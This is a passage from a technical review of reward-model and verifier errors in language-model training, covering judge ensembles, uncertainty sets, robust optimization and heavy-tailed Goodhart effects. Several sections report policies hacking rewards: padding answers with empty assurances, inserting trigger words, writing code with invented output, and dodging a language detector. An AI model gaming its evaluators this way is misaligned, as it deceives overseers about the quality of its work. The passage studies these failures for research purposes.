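With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 points for a single judge and 2.04 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5. The limit for the five judges reaches 2.63 at 322 candidates, which is 32 to the power 1.67. In general, an ensemble has the same limit with $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates as a single judge has with $K$, where $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges (1.67 here). Five independent judges would reach the 2.63 limit at about 34 million candidates.

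This is an upper limit, and the actual overstatement may grow more slowly. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average largest error reached at most 79% of this limit. The simulations confirm that the algebra and the code agree, but they can't show that real errors have thin tails. The limit also holds only if the errors still average zero on the responses being searched. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the judges consistently overrate, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their bound covers it.

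### The effective size of real panels

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Five of them were equivalent to 2.0, and at that correlation even an unlimited number could not exceed 2.6. In a separate test, the panel chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what reward models do, and was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

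The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been about 94% accurate. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but it misses about a tenth of the panel's mistakes. An optimizer could make these unanimous mistakes much more common, because a penalty on disagreement does not discourage them.

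Afrin and Shihab audited five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and measured their errors against a held-out reward model based on Llama. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. It overstated the quality of the best-of-32 response by 33% less than a single model did with one response generator, and by 46% less with another. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. They tested only one panel of four, so these differences may partly reflect which models it contained.

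A second audit fixed this by testing all 31 combinations of the five judges on the same candidate solutions to GSM8K problems, where the exact answer defines quality. On 120 test problems, using all five judges raised the accuracy of the selected solution by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No alternative to the plain mean did measurably better, including the minimum, a penalty on disagreement, and weights chosen to reduce the variance of the mean error. The mean selected a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct solution among their 32 candidates. Modest differences between the rules could easily have gone undetected, because the small model that generated the candidates was right only 3% of the time.

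Disagreement might still help in choosing which data to collect. Afrin and Shihab trained some policies on preference data from prompts with high disagreement and others on data from random prompts. Across three training seeds, the average benefit of choosing prompts by disagreement was 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The experiment was too small to show whether the method works.

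### Ellipsoids around biased labels

An ellipsoidal set needs only one reward model, but it has a similar blind spot. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, includes a version of the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues that uses the matrix

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top + \lambda I$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference in features between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$, $w_i$ gives more weight to pairs that the reward model scores similarly, and $\lambda I$ keeps the set finite. Each new comparison adds to $H$, so along a feature that is uncorrelated with the others, the set's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \times \text{variance of the feature difference}}$.

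The experiments in *RewardUQ* use a simpler version in which every $w_i$ is 1. The width then does not depend on the labels, because reversing a label changes the sign of $\Delta_i$ but leaves $\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$ the same. If annotators had made the opposite choice in every comparison, the set would have the same size and shape around a different centre. The width reflects how often the data varied a feature, so it cannot show whether annotators judged that feature well.

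To see what this means in numbers, suppose that every comparison is between two equally good answers, one of which is 100 words longer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The true weight on length is zero. The fitted weight approaches $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points per 100 words, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.24\,n}$, because each comparison contributes $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ units of information. If the estimate is at its expected value, the 95% range for the weight is:

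| Comparisons | 95% range for the weight on length | Contains the true weight, 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.39 to 1.21 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 | Just misses it |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.53 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.39 to 0.42 | No |

With 10,000 comparisons, even the lowest weight in the range adds 0.37 points to the reward for every 100 words of padding. If another feature had the same 60% bias but varied in only 1% of the comparisons, its range would be ten times as wide, and a pessimistic method would remove nearly all of the unearned reward.

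A larger radius can hide the problem. The ranges above apply to one weight at a time. The set has to be about 33 times as wide to cover all 4,096 weights of a typical last layer at once with 95% probability. If the features are uncorrelated, the range for length at 10,000 comparisons then extends 1.33 points either side of the estimate, and it includes zero until about 108,000 comparisons. But a set that wide in every direction discounts real improvements just as heavily, so developers who tune the radius for performance may well choose a smaller one.

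Checking calibration would not reveal the bias if the held-out labels came from the same annotators, because a reward model that predicts they will choose the longer answer 60% of the time would match their choices. *RewardUQ* partly avoids this problem by testing calibration on a separate benchmark, but it does not test any of the estimates under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize analytically computed sets more generally, because such sets account for the limited number of comparisons but not for what the pretrained network can represent.

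### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Building an ensemble from different pretrained models helps it detect errors that come from pretraining. In the best-of-64 summarization test by Eisenstein and colleagues, the selected summary's score rose by 2.21 points under the largest reward models, which were used to select it. The score rose 89% as much under other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as much under those from different runs. Part of the gain was therefore specific to the pretraining run, and an ensemble that shares a pretrained network detects that part poorly.

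Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give an example of such an inherited preference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama generally favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The pretrained language models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both with identical data and settings.

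Five reward models built on Llama would share the preference for "Freedom", so comparing their scores would not reveal it. Adding a reward model built on Gemma would. But if annotators favour long answers, reward models built on either base will learn to favour them too. Detecting that bias requires labels from a source that doesn't share it.

Variety in pretraining also helps less when the evaluators share a weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on GSM8K by asking language models whether each answer was correct and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its reasoning with empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.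 Averaging evaluators from four model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because most of them accepted the same empty phrases.

An outside measure of quality, or anchor, can expose errors like this. Researchers often use a larger reward model as the anchor, but that model also makes errors. Subtracting its score from every judge's score also subtracts its error from each, so the judges appear to share an error that is really the anchor's. If the anchor's errors are independent of the judges' errors and have variance $\tau^2$, the estimated variance of the judges' mean error is too large by $\tau^2$, while the disagreement among the judges does not change.

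Afrin and Shihab propose computing the judges' errors relative to each of two anchors and taking the covariance between the two sets of results. The anchors' errors cancel out if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and $\tau^2 = 1$, the estimate was 1.63 with one anchor and 0.62 with two.

It is hard to find a learned anchor whose errors are independent of the ensemble's. If an anchor has the same length bias as the ensemble, subtracting its scores removes the bias from the measured errors, and the ensemble looks better than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues may have seen something similar. They detected more reward hacking with a prompted language model that had not learned from their preference data than with a large reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two held-out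 reward models from different families. The rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

Precise guarantees also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the ensemble's error for GSM8K, using the exact answers and a held-out reward model as the two anchors. With 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for estimation error was 0.61, compared with a median estimated variance of 0.017. In all 855 cases they examined, the certified limit was therefore no better than the limit set by the range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

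Preventing a collapse may take far fewer known answers than certifying a limit. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator and included the true answer in some of its prompts. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few are enough. If the evaluator is given the true answer and assigns a wrong solution a 0.01% chance of being correct, the reward is −9.2, so a phrase that fools the evaluator elsewhere brings a large penalty on these problems. This works for mathematics because the answers are known. For length or flattery in open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent is a set of matched pairs judged by people told to look out for that bias.

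## Finding out whether the shape of the error matters as well as its size

An uncertainty set with the wrong shape can still contain the true reward if it is large enough, and the worst-case guarantee then holds. The shape may still matter because the extra size has a drawback, which a small example shows.

### A ball shortens the move without turning it

In the linear model with two features, quality and length, $v$ is again the change in their averages. A penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$ stands in for the KL penalty. The proxy weights are (1, 0.5) and the true weights are (1, −0.5), so the proxy rewards padding even though it makes answers worse.

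Plain optimization maximizes $\hat w\cdot v-\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$, and the best move is $v=\hat w=(1, 0.5)$. Its true gain is $1-0.25=0.75$ before subtracting the quadratic term. The proxy's error is $(0, 1)$, so the smallest ball around the proxy that contains the true weights has radius 1.

| Assumed set | Move (quality, length) | True gain | True gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.125 |
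| Ball of radius 1 | (0.106, 0.053) | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Ball of radius 0.447 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Uncertain along length only, radius 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| *True weights known* | *(1, −0.5)* | *1.25* | *0.625* |

The ball of radius 1 cuts both padding and real improvement in quality by 89%, which leaves the policy with less true gain than it would have with no protection. The set with the same radius but uncertainty only along length removes the padding and keeps all of the improvement in quality.

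This happens with any ball. The robust method maximizes

$$\hat w\cdot v-\varepsilon\lVert v\rVert-\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Among all moves of a given length $t$, the last two terms are equal, so the best move is the one with the largest $\hat w\cdot v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that move points along $\hat w$. The objective is then $(\lVert\hat w\rVert-\varepsilon)\,t-\tfrac12t^2$, which gives

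$$v=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\Big)\,\hat w$$

The direction is the same as under plain optimization. In the example, the ball of radius 1 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty on movement by 9.5. A developer can therefore reach every policy that the ball can produce by tuning that penalty instead.

The proof works whenever the penalty depends on the move $v$ only through the regularizer. If the regularizer is $\tfrac12v^\top Mv$, the matching error set is $\delta^\top M^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, and its penalty, $\varepsilon\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$, again shortens the move without changing its direction. Some ellipsoids therefore have the same effect as a round error set. For small moves, the smallest KL divergence needed to shift the average features by $v$ is about $\tfrac12v^\top S^{-1}v$, where $S$ is the covariance of the features under the reference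 policy. If the compared responses came from that policy, the matrix of feature differences is $\Sigma=2S$. The ellipsoid built from the comparisons then matches the shape of the KL regularizer, so for small moves it acts like a larger $\beta$.

The chi-square penalty behaves the same way, because the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence for small changes in the policy. This may be why Laidlaw and colleagues found so little difference between the two penalties in their RLHF experiment. To show that a set's shape has helped, an experiment must compare the method with ordinary optimization at its best $\beta$, not at one default value.

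The loss from using a ball depends on the angle $\theta$ between the proxy weights and the true weights. If the angle is below 90°, the largest true gain minus cost from any move along $\hat w$ is $\tfrac12\lVert w^*\rVert^2\cos^2\theta$, compared with $\tfrac12\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ for an optimizer that knows the true weights. In the example the angle is 53°, so an optimizer using a ball of any radius can achieve at most 36% of the possible gain. If the true weight on length were 0.3, the limit would be 97%, and shape would hardly matter. An auditor who has estimated the weight errors from matched pairs can calculate this limit before any training, as long as the angle is measured with the same distance as the cost.

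Pessimism applied to each response separately can have even less effect. Suppose the reward of every response has a normal distribution with the same variance $s^2$, so that the robust score is $\hat r-s^2/2\beta$. The KL-regularized optimum is then

$$\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}\,e^{-s^2/2\beta^2}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$$

The penalty is one of the harmless shifts, so it cancels, and the policy is identical whether $s$ is 0.1 or 100.

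### When the wrong direction is worse than no direction

A ball protects against errors that nobody has thought of. Suppose a developer wrongly believes that the proxy's weight on quality is unreliable and its weight on length is sound. A set of radius 1 along quality alone allows that weight to be anywhere from 0 to 2. In the worst case, improving quality then earns no reward, so the robust policy moves by (0, 0.5). It makes its answers longer without improving their quality, for a true gain of −0.25. If the set is uncertain only along some third feature that the proxy ignores, such as the number of bullet points, the policy moves by (1, 0.5), as it would with no protection.

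The ball of radius 1 would have limited the damage in either case. It also covers any other error of size 1 or less, including a bonus for "goblin" that no auditor has found. But it guarantees a gain minus cost of only 0.007 in the example, and a ball of radius 1.12 would stop the policy from moving at all. With the set that is uncertain only along length, any radius of at least 0.5 gives the move (1, 0), so a developer who knows the direction of the error doesn't need to know its size precisely.

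### The same errors on different responses

The linear example changes the assumed set while keeping the error fixed. A complementary test keeps the sizes of the errors and changes which responses have them, and Wahi's five-output example is small enough to do this exactly. The reward error of each response sampled from the reference policy is replaced with a random draw from the same error distribution, regardless of which output it is. About 4% of responses still have a large positive error, but now any output can receive one.

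| n | True reward, original errors | True reward, reassigned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 512 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The errors in both columns have the same average, variance and extreme values. In the original example, only poor outputs receive a large bonus. When the errors are reassigned, good outputs are as likely as poor ones to receive one, so selecting the highest score still favours good outputs.

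Developers can run this test on a real reward model without training a policy. They need a pool of candidate responses to each prompt and a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases, such as whether a math answer is correct. They subtract the quality from the reward model's score, shuffle the resulting errors among the responses to the same prompt, add them back to the quality values, and repeat best-of-n selection. If the selected responses are much better after shuffling, an error model that considers only size will underestimate the damage.

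### Random and systematic errors in training

Reinforcement learning is a stronger test because the policy can learn to produce the responses that a flawed reward scores too highly. The cleanest experiments use verifiers, programs that give a reward of 1 to answers they accept and 0 to the rest. Researchers can start from a perfect verifier, add an error they choose, and still measure true accuracy throughout training.

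Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which also depend on the problem or the response. They trained two language models for 500 steps with each verifier, then tested them on 500 new problems.

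| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3 (1.7B) | Accuracy, OLMo 3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | *20.6%* | *16.2%* |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
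| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo 3 ended 13.5 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The reason for the mild effect is the same as for the ball. If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, its expected reward is

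$$\rho^++J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant cancels, and the KL-regularized optimum becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Jr^*/\beta)$, up to normalization. Random errors therefore have the same effect as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. They change how far the policy moves and not which answers it favours. For example, if the reference policy is right 20% of the time and $\beta=0.25$, the optimum is right 93% of the time with a perfect verifier and 65% of the time when $J=0.5$.

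Systematic rejections also did little lasting harm. The policy stopped using the formula marker, and the verifier then judged its answers correctly. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo 3 got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did the most damage. A verifier that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The training algorithm compares four responses to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so it learns nothing when all four receive a reward of 1. Accuracy stopped improving at that point but did not fall.

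The two keywords had different effects because the policies learned different behavior along with each word. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start of otherwise ordinary and mostly correct reasoning, but with "python" they wrote code they could not run and invented its output. In the example problem above, the policy answered −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. The same patterns of delay, plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

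### Why the initial error rate predicts little

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation. They compute it from the true rewards and average it over the responses $S_t$ that contain a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

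A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than others. They then trained OLMo 3 with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. Four of these runs show how the outcome depends on both conditional advantage and frequency:

| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
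| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one was harmless and the other made the policy collapse into repeating the prompt. The harmful phrase was more frequent, so the algorithm had more chances to reinforce it before the policy learned to solve the problems.

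Such a complete collapse would not occur at the KL-regularized optimum. On a problem where 16% of the initial answers are correct and 12.8% contain the phrase, reweighting by the verifier's score leaves at least 55% of the probability on correct answers, however small $\beta$ is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) may explain the difference. In its simplified model of GRPO, probability eventually concentrates on whichever correct way of answering was most common at the start. If a false acceptance works like one more correct way of answering, a frequent trigger would displace real solutions and a rare one would disappear. This extension is a conjecture, because the paper analyses only random errors.

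In several other results, the initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training ended. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted by removing the half on one side of the correct value. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo 3, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The most destructive error in the table, in which "python" triggered acceptance, had no effect on an instruction-tuned model because that model never wrote the word during training. When "python" triggered acceptance only half the time, the other models didn't exploit it either.

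In one experiment, a verifier that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths mostly just delayed training, because the policy had trouble producing responses of those lengths. But when the range was near 300, the average length under clean training, accuracy levelled off early. A bonus that grows with every added word would be much easier to earn than one that requires a specific length.

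Using the perfect verifier occasionally helped more with some errors than with others. Where training had plateaued, using it once every ten steps was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and the perfect verifier had to be used every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

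### The dispute over random noise

Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. On the optimistic side, Rad and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probability of a wrong answer falls when $J$ is positive, stays constant when $J$ is zero and rises when $J$ is negative. Without a KL penalty, training with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same point as training with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. They estimate that it takes about twice as many steps at $J=0.5$. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the weakened reward, and more training cannot close the gap with a perfect verifier.

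Their experiments on Python programming match the predicted signs. Accuracy started at 12.8% and reached 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.2% at $J=-0.1$. At $J=0.3$ it reached 16.0% when all the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when all were acceptances of wrong ones, so false acceptances reduced accuracy more even when the errors were random. Training lasted only two passes through the data, which is too short to show whether the noisy runs would catch up.

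Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the optimistic reading, arguing that random flips are a poor model of practical verifiers, which are usually deterministic and repeat the same mistake whenever they see the same answer. They also rechecked a dataset that earlier researchers had used as evidence that training works even when every label is wrong, and found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right.

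After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels that really were wrong. On three groups of mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than with a reward that only checked the format of the answer. The wrong labels came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, so a rising reward curve would have been misleading.

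Real annotation errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original version than on the corrected one. A method that corrects for random noise did not reliably help, and on the mathematics data it failed even when given the true noise rate. One would expect this failure from an error set with a single adjustable rate.

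*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reconciles most of these findings by separating kinds of error. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. This 3.9-point drop is compatible with large losses from wrong labels, because the flips don't give the policy a consistent alternative answer to learn.

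Random noise can also do harm. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although $J=0.4$ predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi also report that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The pretraining data of some Qwen models seems to have included popular benchmarks, and one of these models improved by 21.4 points when trained with purely random rewards. There is therefore strong evidence that exploitable errors are worse than random ones, but much weaker evidence about how much random noise is safe.

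### From verifiers to learned reward models

A systematic error in a learned reward model can leave some pressure towards quality, because the score is graded. For example, a reward model that adds one point for length still scores a long correct answer above a long wrong one, whereas a verifier that accepts every response containing "python" gives no further credit for being correct. A complete collapse is therefore less likely with the reward model, unless the behaviour that earns the bonus interferes with quality.

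A verifier's reward cannot exceed 1, so once every response receives that reward, exploiting the error further cannot increase it. A score that rises with each added word has no such ceiling, and the policy can keep padding its responses until the KL penalty or another part of the reward stops it. The plateaus that Egashira and colleagues observed could therefore become slow declines under a learned reward model.

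Gupta and Joshi's review mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, but it covers some other learned rewards. When a model that scores individual reasoning steps supplied the entire reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in language model judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find biases less related to the task. As with the keywords, the damage depended on whether the policy came across the behaviour early.

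The closest evidence on preference-style rewards is the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues in which the policy learned to overuse "possibly". Together, these results support distinguishing random from systematic errors in learned reward models. Specific thresholds, such as $J=0$, do not apply to these models, because a graded score has no single rate of false acceptance.

### Rare but enormous errors

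An error can also be dangerous because of its tail, the rare, extreme values in its distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. For any target proxy reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

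The proof constructs such a policy. Take the responses that score above some high threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$, without otherwise changing the policy. Since these responses are worth at least $t$ points each, the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ rises. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and the policy must gain at least 10 points. The required KL divergence is about 0.15 when $t$ is 1,000 and 0.0003 when $t$ is one million. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of $t$.

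The true reward barely changes, provided it has a thin tail, because the policy behaves as before on all but a tiny share of occasions. When the error is heavy-tailed, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(e/\beta)]$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no finite shift can bring the error into the set assumed by the KL penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them.

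Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have thin tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, as long as the true reward has no upper bound. Without independence, thin tails are not enough for safety. In their example, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Although the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, almost all responses with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of these responses approaches 0. The limit is actually 1, since a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to reach a given score, but stronger selection still eventually stops helping.

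Real reward models looked thin-tailed in tests by Kwa and colleagues. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average and was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the two reward models in the study are old, so the results are modest evidence about current models. They still suggest, as Kwa and colleagues conclude, that the overoptimization seen by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depend on the response.

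Other limits on the policy handle heavy tails better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion post, notes that capping the odds ratio for each action still gives a positive true reward. A cap on the probability ratio shows why this controls the error. If no response can become more than $k$ times as likely as under the reference policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\max(e,0)]$$

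The right-hand side is finite whenever the average error is finite. Best-of-n selection imposes such a cap, with $k=n$, because it can only return one of the $n$ samples.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\alpha\big],\qquad\alpha>1$$

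At $\alpha=2$ the Rényi divergence equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so it is closely related to the chi-square penalty. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, in which the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $\exp(-t^\theta)$ with $\theta$ below 1. In their experiments, the proxy also agreed better with a held-out reward when they used Rényi divergence than when they used KL. However, a finite proxy gain need not be a true gain. For example, a steady bonus of half a point per hundred words has a thin tail whenever response length does, and a stronger penalty on rare responses will only reduce real improvement along with the padding.

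The tail of the proxy's scores can still inform how cautiously to select a response. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates this tail and uses it to adjust between optimistic and pessimistic selection, without quality labels. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a more direct audit, which checks whether the responses the proxy ranks highest in a fixed pool are also the best by a true measure of quality. The audit needs labelled outcomes, but it can reveal a systematic bias at the top of the ranking even when the scores look normal.

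## Choosing an error set that fits the measured errors

A matched-pair audit produces a list of biased features with an estimated error for each, which a developer still has to turn into an uncertainty set. The methods for doing this need different inputs, from a few extra reward models to examples of edits that should leave the score unchanged. They fail in different ways when those inputs are incomplete, but one cleanup step helps with all of them.

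### Leaving out differences that cannot affect behaviour

Two reward functions that rank all policies alike don't need separate places in the set. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, such functions differ only by the harmless shifts that depend on the prompt. For an agent that acts over many steps, there are more of them. Let $g$ be any function of the agent's situation $s$, and add $\gamma g(s') - g(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs:

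$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma g(s_{t+1})-g(s_t)\big]=-g(s_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same distribution of situations, so all their average totals change by the same amount.

In work on reward shaping, Liu and colleagues keep only one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, which makes training easier without changing the worst case. On eight control tasks and video games, adding this step to KL-penalized training raised returns by 12% to 108%. In a walking task with perturbed rewards, performance worsened steadily as they added the removed part back. None of these tasks used a language-model reward model.

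For reward models, the same idea is most useful when measuring uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On reasoning prompts, the variance across the ten models averaged 4.71 for the preferred response's score but only 0.09 for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. On chat prompts, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. Most of the disagreement on reasoning prompts is therefore a shift that moves both scores together, which no policy can exploit, and an error set based on the raw spread would be far too wide. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each reward model's average score for the prompt before measuring the spread.

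### Shaping the set by the covariance of the errors

Banerjee and colleagues treat the scores of all possible responses as one random vector, $R \sim \mathcal N(r^*, \Sigma)$. The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the uncertainty of each score, and the other entries record which errors tend to occur together. They define risk as the probability that optimization leaves the policy no better than the reference policy.

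Suppose the policy may change its probabilities by $d$ as long as $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$ stays below a limit, where the matrix $H$ determines which changes are expensive. Leaving aside the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the best change is proportional to $H^{-1}R$. Its true gain is proportional to $u\cdot R$, where $u=H^{-1}r^*$. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean $u\cdot r^*$ and variance $u^\top\Sigma u$, so

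$$\text{risk}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{u\cdot r^*}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma\,u}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk is lowest when $u$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}r^*$, which means choosing $H=\Sigma$. The policy then moves least in the directions where the scores are least reliable. For small moves, the KL penalty corresponds to an $H$ that contains only the reference policy's probabilities, so it ignores the errors.

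If errors on different responses are unrelated, the update simplifies to

$$d(y)\;\propto\;\frac{R(y)-c}{\sigma^2(y)}$$

where $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of the score and $c$ is the average score weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. For example, let three responses have scores 3, 2 and 1 with variances 4, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted average is 1.55, and the changes are in the ratio 0.36 to 1.82 to −2.18. The second response gains five times as much probability as the first, even though the first has the highest score.

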